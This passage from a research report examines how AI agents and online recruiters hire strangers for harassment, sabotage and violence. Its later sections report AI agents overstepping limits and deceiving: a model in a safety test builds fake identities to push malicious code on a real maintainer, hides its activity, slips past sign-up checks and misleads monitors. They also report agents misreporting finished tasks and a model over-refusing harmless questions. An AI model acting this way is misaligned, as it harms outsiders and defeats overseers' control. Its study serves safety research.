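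Only the platform can check whether several orders or profiles share a payment method, an internet connection or a device. Miller's two orders came from one connection on successive days, which was enough for investigators with a subpoena to identify him. Grindr could also check more easily than Herrick whether each new profile resembled the ones he had already reported. A report from the target makes these records useful because it tells the company which account to examine. Herrick supplied dozens of reports, so a lack of information can't explain why the profiles kept appearing.

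Other patterns show up only when several companies' records are combined. Childs's seven pizzas came through several pizza vendors and one delivery app, so each business probably saw only one or two orders to her address. The eBay staff spread their orders even more widely, and no single seller had a record of all three of the cockroaches, the wreath and the book.

In the judges' case, people rather than companies noticed that the deliveries were connected. Childs mentioned her first pizza at a meeting of judges and heard a couple of weeks later that the Marshals were looking into similar deliveries. Judges have since reported new deliveries to the Marshals as they arrive. Most people have no such meeting and no agency collecting their reports. State judges can't call on the Marshals either (The 19th, 2025) and depend on state law and local police.

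Delivery companies could share a list of protected addresses, but a list of judges' homes held by every pizza chain in the country would be very useful to harassers. Shops could instead ask the recipient to confirm an order before sending it, which would not require a list, although harassers could use the confirmation requests to pester people. Security analysts told CBS News (*Federal judges targeted nationwide by "pizza doxxings"*) that a fake order may also be a way to check whether an address is right. A confirmation system would therefore have to avoid telling the sender how the recipient answered.

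### What AI has done so far

The clearest case of AI bringing strangers to someone's home is that of James Florence, a Massachusetts man who agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking. According to federal court filings, he used two public chatbot sites to create bots that impersonated one of his victims, a university professor, and gave them her home address and other personal details. The bots held sexual conversations with users of the sites and invited them to her home.

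Florence chose the victim, collected the information and wrote the bots' instructions, and the AI handled the conversations. Herrick's ex-boyfriend had to keep up chats with many men himself, which took time and gave him many chances to get bored or make a mistake. A chatbot can talk to all of them at once, even while its creator is asleep.

No published account of the pizzas sent to judges describes AI choosing the targets or placing the orders. Some of the work would suit an agent, such as following court rulings, searching property records for addresses and filling in order forms. But a few people with a news feed and a list of addresses could also have sent 103 pizzas, so we can't infer from the number whether software was involved.

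The closest example of this kind of harassment on RentAHuman is a request to track down a named person in San Francisco. The customer may have been a process server, an old friend or a stalker. The named person might have known which, but the customer could post the request without anyone checking with them first.

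## Recruitment for sabotage and violence through messaging apps

The couriers who delivered pizzas to judges' homes did not know they were helping to harass anyone. But states and criminal gangs have found willing strangers online even for obvious crimes, such as burning down a warehouse.

### A warehouse fire in Leyton

In March 2024 Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire, organised an arson attack on a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. He had contacted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, on the messaging app Telegram and offered to carry out missions, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*. Another man, Jake Reeves, recruited three more to carry out the attack. One of them poured fuel on the doors and lit it while another streamed the attack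 live to Earl. The damage and repairs cost about £1 million.

The Independent reported from the court that Earl and Reeves never left their bedrooms. Like the trade in fake reviews, the arrangement involved a distant customer, an organiser, and workers who sent back files as proof. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, Reeves to 12 and the three hired men to between seven and nine.

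### Russia's hired saboteurs

Russia's own officers carried out 64 percent of Russia-linked incidents in Europe before 2022 but have carried out fewer than 10 percent since 2024, according to figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly that Cole (2026) reports in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, so Moscow needed other people to do the work.

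The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of these people. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 known perpetrators. About 95 percent of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records, and about half had travelled to the target country just for the job. Eleven were under 18, the youngest 16, but the largest group was people from former Soviet states in their thirties to fifties, often unemployed or in debt. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 such agents and also found that they were typically men in their mid-thirties.

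Estimates of the trend in Russian sabotage differ. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) counted 16 percent more sabotage in the 12 months to September 2026 than in the year before, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents with explosives from four to 11. The percentages published with those numbers imply that incidents of all kinds fell from roughly 100 to just under 90. Russia therefore seems to be carrying out fewer incidents overall, but more violent ones. Dragonfly, which uses the looser category of "hybrid attacks", puts the rise at 62 percent.

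ICCT's dataset has 12 incidents from the second half of 2025 and early 2026, whereas IISS recorded 61 between September and December 2025. IISS probably counts more kinds of activity, and ICCT's recent total is likely to grow because many plots become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its February update, 29 happened before July 2025. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years.

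### Iranian errands in Israel

*Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reports that Israeli authorities have arrested dozens of people accused of working with Iranian agents since the first major case surfaced in September 2024. On 6 December 2026, *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (Israel National News, 2026) reported six more arrests, including a soldier's.

According to Iran International, Oded Ailam, a former head of counter-terrorism at the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, wrote that recruiters offer thousands of Israelis easy cash without serious screening. The first jobs can be trivial. One recruit had to buy and photograph a packet of cigarettes, and another had to send video of a hotel lobby, according to New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis were recruited via Telegram to spy for Iran*. The cigarette photograph was presumably useful to Iran only as evidence that the recruit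 would follow an instruction and send proof.

Handlers then ask for more serious jobs. Many recruits start by painting political graffiti and sending a photograph of it, then go on to gather intelligence or join assassination plots, according to The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran*. An official quoted in Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* described a progression from hanging flyers to setting vehicles on fire. ICCT found a similar pattern in Europe, where pay often rose with the seriousness of the job.

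Some of the accused are in their teens or early twenties. Saltzman's *Israelis who spy for Iran* describes charges against a 14-year-old who allegedly carried out tasks for cryptocurrency after a recruiter made contact on Telegram in April 2025. Walla's Hebrew-language report *Espionage Missions and Payment in Crypto* describes another case, in which handlers allegedly asked five people aged 19 to 22 to photograph military bases and the homes of security officials, and gave them a task that involved hiding chlorine.

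The published totals are hard to reconcile. Ynet gives 35 indictments and about 60 defendants, while Israel National News quotes police as saying there are more than 60 cases. The Jerusalem Post cites a report by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, for about 25 people indicted in 2025 and more than 35 indictments, which makes little sense unless some people were indicted more than once. These are also mostly accusations. The Hebrew article *You Heard About Them When They Were Arrested on Suspicion of Spying for Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported in October 2026 that courts had not yet decided the great majority of cases, although some defendants had received long prison terms.

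### Teenagers hired to kill

In March 2025, a teenage boy who had been recruited to kill shot dead a 16-year-old called Rio in Stockholm. *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'*, an ABC News investigation by Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues (2026), reports that Rio had just left a gym with friends, and that detectives told his mother he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. Officials told ABC News that gangs look for recruits as young as 13 on gaming sites and messaging apps.

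Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this trade "violence as a service". In April 2025 it launched GRIMM, a task force led by the Swedish police. Eight countries took part at first, according to the Norwegian police's *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), and 11 do now. The task force made 193 arrests in its first six months, according to Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM*, and 280 in its first year, according to the Associated Press's *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (2026). It also identified more than 1,400 people with links to the trade, Euronews (2026) reported.

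The first 193 people arrested were 84 suspected recruiters, 63 suspected perpetrators, 40 people who had helped in other ways and six suspected instigators, according to Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025). There may be few instigators to catch, because one can order many attacks. They can also give orders from another country. In August and September 2026, police arrested five suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France, including a man in Paris suspected of instigating preparations for a murder, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026).

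Gangs and states may share the same recruits. ICCT found few Russian incidents in Scandinavia, despite the region's strong support for Ukraine, and suggested that Russia might have subcontracted some operations there to Iran, which has used the Swedish criminal network Foxtrot. If this hypothesis is correct, the count of Russian attacks is too low because some look like Iranian operations or gang crime.

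### What the recruits knew

Many recruits know that a job is illegal but not who ordered it. The three men hired for the Leyton fire did not know they were working for Wagner. Three FM's *Gang involved in arson attack on London warehouse for Wagner Group jailed* reports that the judge still found the attack had a "terrorist connection", whether or not the men were aware of it. ICCT identified only 26 perpetrators with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and all but one of them knew they were acting for Russian intelligence.

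Recruiters also lie about the target. After one hired arsonist failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. IISS reports that some other recruits do not know what is in the packages they carry. The rideshare drivers who collected cash for scammers were in the same position.

In Israel, most of the people detained in the early cases thought they were answering real job offers and did not see the danger even after several assignments, according to New Lines Magazine. Prosecutors in a later case allege that the main defendant knew from the start that he was working with a hostile actor, The Jerusalem Post reported. Suspects and prosecutors each have a strong motive to describe what the suspect knew in a way that helps their own case. Someone asked to film a hotel lobby could be honestly confused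 about the purpose, unlike someone asked to burn a car.

### Pay, proof and failure

In May 2024 a 17-year-old Ukrainian planted a time bomb in an IKEA store in Vilnius, Lithuania, causing a fire and about €485,000 in damage. His handlers had promised him and an accomplice €10,000 and a BMW for a series of attacks, but never paid, according to The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* (2025). Earl was to get £9,000 for the Leyton fire, but his handlers reportedly reduced the payment because he had not waited for their final confirmation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia uses ex-Wagner operatives to recruit disposable saboteurs in Europe* (2026).

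| Job | Offer | Payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of vandalism against a British mosque | £100 | Not known | ICCT |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 | Not known | ICCT |
| Leyton warehouse fire | £9,000 | Reportedly less | The Moscow Times |
| Attacks in three countries, including the Vilnius bombing | €10,000 and a BMW, for two people | Nothing | The Insider |
| Sabotage by people who travelled to the target country | Not known | Mostly a few hundred euros | ICCT |
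| Tasks for Iran in Israel | Not known | Nearly always a few hundred dollars at most | New Lines Magazine |

A handler who already has a video of the fire has little reason to pay for it, and the worker can hardly complain. The RentAHuman worker who wasn't paid for following a page and sending a screenshot had the same problem, with much less at stake. Handlers can't trust workers either. After a network working for Russian military intelligence attempted arson at a Lithuanian manufacturer in 2024, it sent a Cuban citizen to inspect the damage.

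Video proof also puts the organiser at risk. Police found videos of the Leyton fire on Earl's phone, and the live stream became evidence in court. The Vilnius bomber had filmed another fire, at a Warsaw shopping centre, on instructions from a contact in Russia, according to Polish prosecutors quoted by Polskie Radio. Police arrested him five days after the bombing, when he went back to Vilnius for a bag of explosives. He then cooperated, and the court reduced his sentence. About 90 percent of the perpetrators in ICCT's data worked with at least one other person, so one arrested person can often lead police to others.

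The published success rate nevertheless looks high. In an earlier version of the ICCT dataset, the perpetrators carried out 89 of 110 plots and the authorities foiled 21, according to *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus*, an article about the ICCT report. But someone who takes a first payment and disappears, or loses their nerve on the way to the target, will rarely appear in such a count. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, the director of an Estonian security think tank, called the mass recruitment "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed, and added that it costs very little. The high success rate and Kannik's description can both be accurate if most people who receive a message never do anything, while those who reach a target usually do some damage.

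Israeli officials think Iran's handlers made this worse by being impatient. All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring* reports that the handlers moved from requesting graffiti to requesting assassinations far faster than Israel does with its own agents in Iran. Even so, the officials believe Iran got better information about some locations by collecting it from many people.

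Schuurman found that more than a third of these recruits had taken part in several operations and over a quarter had worked in several countries, although journalists and officials often call them disposable. These shares may be too high for recruits in general, since each new operation gives police another chance to catch the person. Riehle (2026), by contrast, worries that the word "disposable" draws attention away from agents who have not been caught and are moving on to harder jobs.

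Hired strangers therefore suit an organiser who can approach thousands of people and has little preference about which warehouse is set on fire, but they are poorly suited to a particular job that must be done on a particular day.

### Why recruiters use Telegram

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has described a "gig-economy of sabotage", according to Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*. But the recruiters in these cases mostly used messaging and social apps rather than gig marketplaces. They have not explained why, so their reasons have to be inferred.

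Marketplace moderation gives recruiters more reason to use messaging apps for later tasks than for early ones. Almost any errand app would accept a request to film a hotel lobby, and RentAHuman left listings for bulk accounts up for their full term. But an advertisement for arson would break any marketplace's rules, and a recruiter who has to ask openly for something illegal does not want a marketplace's staff to be able to read the message.

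Payments are another risk for the handler, because a card payment held in escrow leaves records at both the marketplace and a bank. Several of the Israeli defendants allegedly received cryptocurrency, which also leaves records but doesn't require the handler to open a customer account. The worker loses more than the handler by leaving the marketplace, because escrow would have made it harder to cheat the Vilnius bomber.

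Recruiters probably use messaging apps rather than gig marketplaces mainly because they need people willing to break the law. On a gig marketplace, they would have to approach ordinary workers, who have ratings to protect and could report the request with one click. On Telegram, many likely candidates have already gathered in one place. *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik, 2025) reports that Russian recruiters watch pro-Kremlin channels for candidates, and that a single like can attract their attention. Gangs look for teenagers on the apps they already use. ICCT reports that recruiters used TikTok as well as Telegram to reach young people, sometimes presenting the tasks as challenges, and that friends often brought each other in.

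The two kinds of site are not always distinct. Russia's Internet Research Agency used Craigslist for one of its stunts in 2016, and Recorded Future (2026) linked a front called VIPEmployment to an online persona used by Iran's intelligence ministry. Some recruitment through errand apps may also have gone unnoticed.

### Attempts to stop the recruitment

Germany began a campaign in September 2025 with the slogan "Don't Become a Disposable Agent", according to Grey Dynamics' *Russia’s “Disposable” Agents*. In the IISS figures, Germany's share of incidents fell from 51 percent in the wave of late 2024 and early 2025 to 20 percent in August and September 2026. The campaign may have helped, but Russia could also have changed its targets, and Poland had the largest share in both of the later waves. A warning to people in Germany would also do little to stop saboteurs who arrive from abroad for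 a single job.

Israeli security officials have asked a rabbi to warn the public about the recruitment, and prosecutors have brought many cases, but police told Ynet that it has not stopped. That doesn't prove the warnings failed, since nobody knows how many people ignored a recruiter's message because of them.

It is just as hard to tell what deters the organisers. Russian sabotage dropped sharply in early 2025, to only four incidents in six months by one count. Western efforts were probably part of the reason, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), although this is difficult to prove. The later rise in the IISS figures suggests that any deterrent effect was temporary.

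Europol has asked technology companies to detect and block recruitment, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. GRIMM flagged more than 14,000 online accounts in its first year, according to AcademicJobs, a recruitment site and a weak source for police statistics. Even if the number is right, it only measures how much police found, and a recruiter can replace a closed account in minutes. Moderators, like marketplaces, struggle to spot recruitment because an offer of quick cash for a simple task looks much like ordinary spam until the private conversation begins.

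### Signs of AI in the recruiting

Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that AI, new technology and the number of young people online had created a "heaven for criminal networks". The remark is too general to show whether AI systems were choosing recruits, writing to them or doing something else.

The name of Earl's Telegram contact, Privet Bot, is not evidence of AI either. A Telegram bot is an account that a program operates, and the program might just pass messages to a person. European security agencies believe that a bot of that name is connected to Russian intelligence, according to UNITED24 Media's *Telegram Bot Allegedly Recruits Pro-Russian Supporters in Europe for Espionage and Sabotage*.

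Meduza's *We need eyes and ears* (2025) describes how a Novaya Gazeta Europe journalist, posing as a willing helper, messaged a recruiting bot that a pro-war Telegram channel had advertised. The bot asked which city the journalist lived in and whether their workplace had ties to military enterprises, then requested photographs and videos of NATO activity. The first reply took up to half an hour, which would be slow for a chatbot but quick for a person with other recruits to answer.

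## What an AI agent changes: coordination costs, failure points and model refusals

Whether or not an AI agent ran that recruiting bot, one could take over the task of replying to recruits from a human organiser. An organiser also has to plan and post the jobs, check proof that they were done, and pay the workers. Agents make nearly all of this less work, but they don't supply the money, a verified identity or a stranger who agrees to do the job.

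### The work an agent can take over

Rapid bursts of listings on RentAHuman suggest that an agent needs only minutes to plan and post jobs. The risk is that nobody checks such a quick plan against the facts before the jobs go out. A person would probably have noticed that the painter the agent Luna picked for its San Francisco shop was in Afghanistan.

An agent saves the most time by answering applicants. At RentAHuman's median of 29 applications per listing, ten listings could bring in nearly 300 people with questions. An agent can reply to all of them at any hour, though not always sensibly. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts, a chat server and virtual machines in February 2026, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it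 had already answered because nobody had said when to stop. Fixing this took several days of rewording. Many errors of that kind would make it hard for an organiser to stay inconspicuous.

Checking workers' proof is riskier to delegate to an agent. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported a task as complete when it was not. One agent was asked to delete a confidential email but had no function for doing so, so it reset its whole mail set-up and lost access to its mail without confirming that the email was gone. An agent that misjudges its own work may also accept a stale photograph from a worker. In a plan with several stages, a step wrongly marked as done is worse than a visible failure, because nobody will retry the step.

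The same agents gave away sensitive information and took instructions from people who did not own them. This would be a serious flaw in an agent trying to organise a harmful task secretly, because an applicant who asked what the other jobs were for might be told.

The February agents also showed little initiative and kept asking people for detailed instructions, even after being told to work alone. That finding was soon out of date. In August, a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it booked one weeks further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another person from the waitlist, as Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had no part in the request.

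In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that around 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on a shared board in one week, and that agents had begun picking up tasks from one another. Dividing up a job and passing on the unfinished parts is a large share of what an organiser does, although these agents were not hiring people.

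### What still takes money, a name and consent

At RentAHuman's median price of $25, ten jobs cost $250 whether a person or an agent organises them. An agent saves the organiser time but doesn't reduce what the workers are paid, so it matters most in campaigns made of many tiny tasks. A thousand social media posts at the 2020 average of $0.16 cost $160. Checking a thousand links by hand, at 30 seconds each, takes more than eight hours, and paying someone to do it could easily cost more than the posts. Saving a few hours hardly matters to someone paying £9,000 for a warehouse fire.

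Accounts are harder to get. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. An owner who wants the agent to succeed can lend it an account, a card and a phone number, but then the order can be traced to the owner. Sign-up checks are therefore a bigger obstacle to an agent that is overreaching without an owner's help, and to an owner who wants to stay hidden.

AI agents have not made it any easier to get people to agree to tasks. Most openings on RentAHuman went unfilled, and an agent's constant reminders can put people off, as they did the reporter Reece Rogers.

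An agent can also replace an accomplice. Dylan Earl relied on Jake Reeves to find the men who set the Leyton fire, and any of the five could have told the police. An agent will not back out from fear or trade information for a shorter sentence. But if it runs on a company's servers, the company has access to what it wrote, which may include the whole plan.

### Ten steps, with and without back-ups

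Some simple arithmetic shows why long plans are fragile, and what an organiser pays for making them sturdier. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each done by one worker, and each step works 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten work is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

Now suppose the organiser hires two workers for every step. A step fails only if both workers fail, which happens 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and the chance that all ten steps work rises to

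0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent.

But the plan now involves 20 people instead of ten, and any of them might report it. If each worker has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report goes from

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent to 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

These rates are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for harmful jobs.

To find out whether the back-ups are worth it, we need to know what a report does. Suppose that a single report ends the plan, and that a worker who reports a job doesn't also do it, so the 2 percent who report are part of the 10 percent who fail. With *n* workers on each step, the chance of finishing without a report is then

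(0.98ⁿ − 0.08ⁿ)¹⁰

where 0.98ⁿ is the chance that none of the workers on a step reports it, and 0.08ⁿ is the chance that they all fail quietly.

| Workers on each step | All ten steps done | At least one report | Done with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| Two at once | 90% | 33% | 62% |
| Three at once | 99% | 45% | 54% |
| A second only if the first fails | 90% | 20% | 75% |

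Hiring a second worker helps the organiser a great deal, but hiring a third makes things worse. If 5 percent of workers reported the job instead of 2 percent, with the failure rate unchanged, hiring two at once would have no advantage over hiring one.

The approach in the last row looks best for the organiser because it uses only 11 workers on average, but it also takes time and requires an organiser who can tell when a step has failed. Curcio's decoys had to be outside the bank on the day of the robbery, so retrying the next morning would have been useless.

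The most doubtful assumption is that workers fail independently of one another. Two workers on the same step get the same instructions, so a wrong address makes both fail. If shared mistakes like this account for half of each worker's 10 percent chance of failure, a plan with two workers per step succeeds only 58 percent of the time, not 90 percent. An agent that bases every job posting on the same mistake could make several steps fail at once.

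Reports are not independent either. Two people who read the same harmless-looking listing will probably both suspect nothing, so the second adds less than 2 percent to the risk, which helps the organiser. But two couriers who arrive at one door for the same parcel will each wonder about the other, and a platform that investigates one report may find every job the account posted.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If one step works only 30 percent of the time, the plan can't succeed more often than that, however reliable the other nine are. The model also leaves out the chance that nobody accepts a job, which is optimistic given RentAHuman's record.

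Finally, many harmful campaigns can succeed even if some of their tasks fail. Someone who sends ten unwanted pizzas to a judge doesn't need all ten to arrive. If each has a 90 percent chance of arriving, at least seven would arrive about 99 percent of the time, which would be enough to frighten the judge. The low odds of completing every step in a long chain are therefore reassuring about elaborate robberies, but not about harassment or fake reviews.

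### The fake accounts in a British safety test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network built for the purpose. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which acted outside the exercise's limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

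In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

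Mythos 5 produced a small astroturfing campaign to sway a person who was blocking its technical goal, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. It created the supporters itself, whereas a human organiser in 2011 would have paid a crowd of workers to provide them.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had left internet access on, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise nearly impossible to solve within the rules. But that mistake can't fully explain the model's behavior, because it behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct.

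Another possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainers were part of the exercise. It called them "personas" in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

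Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers use such assistants.

They also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, and three other models did so in at most 1 percent of runs. The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that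 the results it was getting were fabricated.

When Mythos 5 gave up, it mostly cited practical barriers, such as blocked email and a CAPTCHA on a sign-up page, rather than harm. Account checks evidently help, but they are not dependable. In the real incident, the model got past GitHub's checks with an anonymity network and a proxy service. One agent in AISI's exercise left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a single successful sign-up can serve many agents.

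Neither the incident nor the replays involved a hired worker, and hacking exercises may bring out behaviour that ordinary errands don't. But a CAPTCHA stopped some of these runs, and in 2023 GPT-4 got a Taskrabbit worker to solve one. Agents that treat obstacles this way will have a reason to hire people.

A second case happened outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating AI agents. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

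### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

Mythos 5's answers were better than its conduct, and smaller models show a similar gap when somebody does ask for harm. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put harmful requests to five models, first as plain chat and then with tools the model could operate, such as one for sending a wire transfer. They measured

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat.

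Divergence ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289. Command R scored better partly because it used a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

Adding safety reminders to the model's standing instructions cut Gemma 3 27B's divergence from 25 to 3 percent, but Qwen's only from 63 to 39 percent. The requests with tools were also worded differently from the chat versions because they named the tool to use, which may explain some of the divergence. This doesn't make the results much less worrying, because a customer would word an order in the same practical way.

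The test covered only single actions by fairly small models. AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that take several steps, is closer to an organiser's work, but refusals there can be given for different reasons. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite only a lack of tools. The second kind would disappear once somebody connected the model to a marketplace.

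Refusal rates also vary widely between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 percent of prompts in the baseline version, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none. Opus 4.7 also refused 92 percent of the harmless questions, so its high refusal rate reflects blanket caution as much as good judgement. If a model were that cautious about errands, customers would find it useless and switch to another.

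### Usage policies and monitoring

AI providers forbid most of the campaigns described so far. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban harassment, fraud, scams, spam, impersonation and violence. OpenAI's guidance on political campaigning also rules out fake endorsements, fake comments and other astroturfing. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) had already told customers not to use OpenAI's agent to mislead others.

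Anthropic's new policy took effect on 12 November. It combines scattered rules into a section on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity, which covers both commercial and political deception (Anthropic, *2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). Anthropic's rules for agents also prohibit coordinated harassment, click farming and running several accounts to evade detection. Paying strangers to do these things would presumably break the same rules.

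The policies are vaguer about errands. OpenAI requires human review before software takes high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment and anything that materially affects a person's safety. Sending a courier to a dangerous house might qualify, but the policy doesn't mention hiring people or physical tasks, and an order for a parcel pickup does not look high-stakes. Anthropic has added controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide to the changes, describes a reworked section on machines, so the controls are probably meant for robots and other equipment rather than hired people. If so, an agent that hires a person for a physical task may face fewer requirements than one that uses a machine.

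A rule matters only if the provider can detect violations. The provider has an advantage over the marketplace because it can see the request behind a listing and often the agent's reasoning, whereas the marketplace sees only the listing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. It covers only operations the company caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many were missed.

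Motivated reasoning also weakens monitoring, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a false justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, after an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have failed to flag Mythos 5 for this reason. AISI caught its own case when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, a cruder signal that didn't require anyone to judge the agent's reasoning.

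### Models that run without a provider

All five models that Gupta and colleagues tested are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Someone who runs one on their own computer has no account for a provider to close. No company reads the transcripts either, so even if the licence forbids fraud, nobody is in a position to notice a breach.

The person running the model also controls its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues found a signal inside each model they studied that tends to be weaker before an unsafe tool call. When one unsafe and one safe case were picked at random, the signal ranked them correctly 76 to 86 percent of the time. A company could build a useful alarm on this signal, but a customer planning harassment would have no reason to install one.

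The work also doesn't require the most capable model. Four of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and could send email, chat and run programs. They were clumsy, but writing a listing and answering questions about it is easier than breaking into a network. Provider controls are therefore most effective against misuse by people who use whichever chatbot is most convenient, and against overreach by agents that ordinary customers run on hosted models. A determined organiser can largely avoid these controls by choosing a different model.

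### When the model sees only one fragment

Even a hosted model with good judgement can refuse a task only if it has some sign that the task is harmful. If a person asks an agent to arrange a robbery and the agent divides the work, the agent has the whole plan and is better placed to refuse than any worker. But the person can remove that advantage by dividing the work before involving the agent. A model asked only to advertise for landscapers in reflective vests would have had no more information than the men who answered Curcio's advertisement.

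The same goes for the Cameo requests and the parcel pickup in Ohio. Better training would not give a model a fact that the text leaves out. A model could refuse every unexplained parcel pickup, but most people sending parcels don't give a reason, and someone with a bad reason could lie about it.

A provider can sometimes put the pieces back together if they all came through one account. It can't if the customer wrote one listing with Claude, another with ChatGPT and a third by hand, though the marketplace might still receive all three.

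## Checking who the customer is and how they pay

A marketplace can easily connect three listings posted from one account. To connect listings posted from three accounts, it has to know that the same person or firm is behind them all. Most gig marketplaces would struggle to find this out because they check their workers much more carefully than their customers.

### What the marketplaces check

Checks on a new account establish different things. An email or phone check shows that someone can receive a code. A payment-card check shows that a bank will honour the card. A document and face check compares a government ID with a new selfie, and a business check confirms that a firm is registered.

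Taskrabbit is the clearest example of a platform that checks workers more closely than customers. Every worker must pass an identity check, according to Taskrabbit's *Identity Verification Process*, and workers in the United States must also pass a criminal record check, according to its *Overview of Trust and Safety*. Customers provide contact details and a payment method. Taskrabbit has good reason to vet people who enter customers' homes, but workers also take a risk when they go to a stranger's address.

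Under Taskrabbit's (2024) terms of service, customers are responsible for anyone they authorise to book for them and for everything done under their password. The second rule would cover an AI agent using the account, but it helps an investigator only if the name on the account is real.

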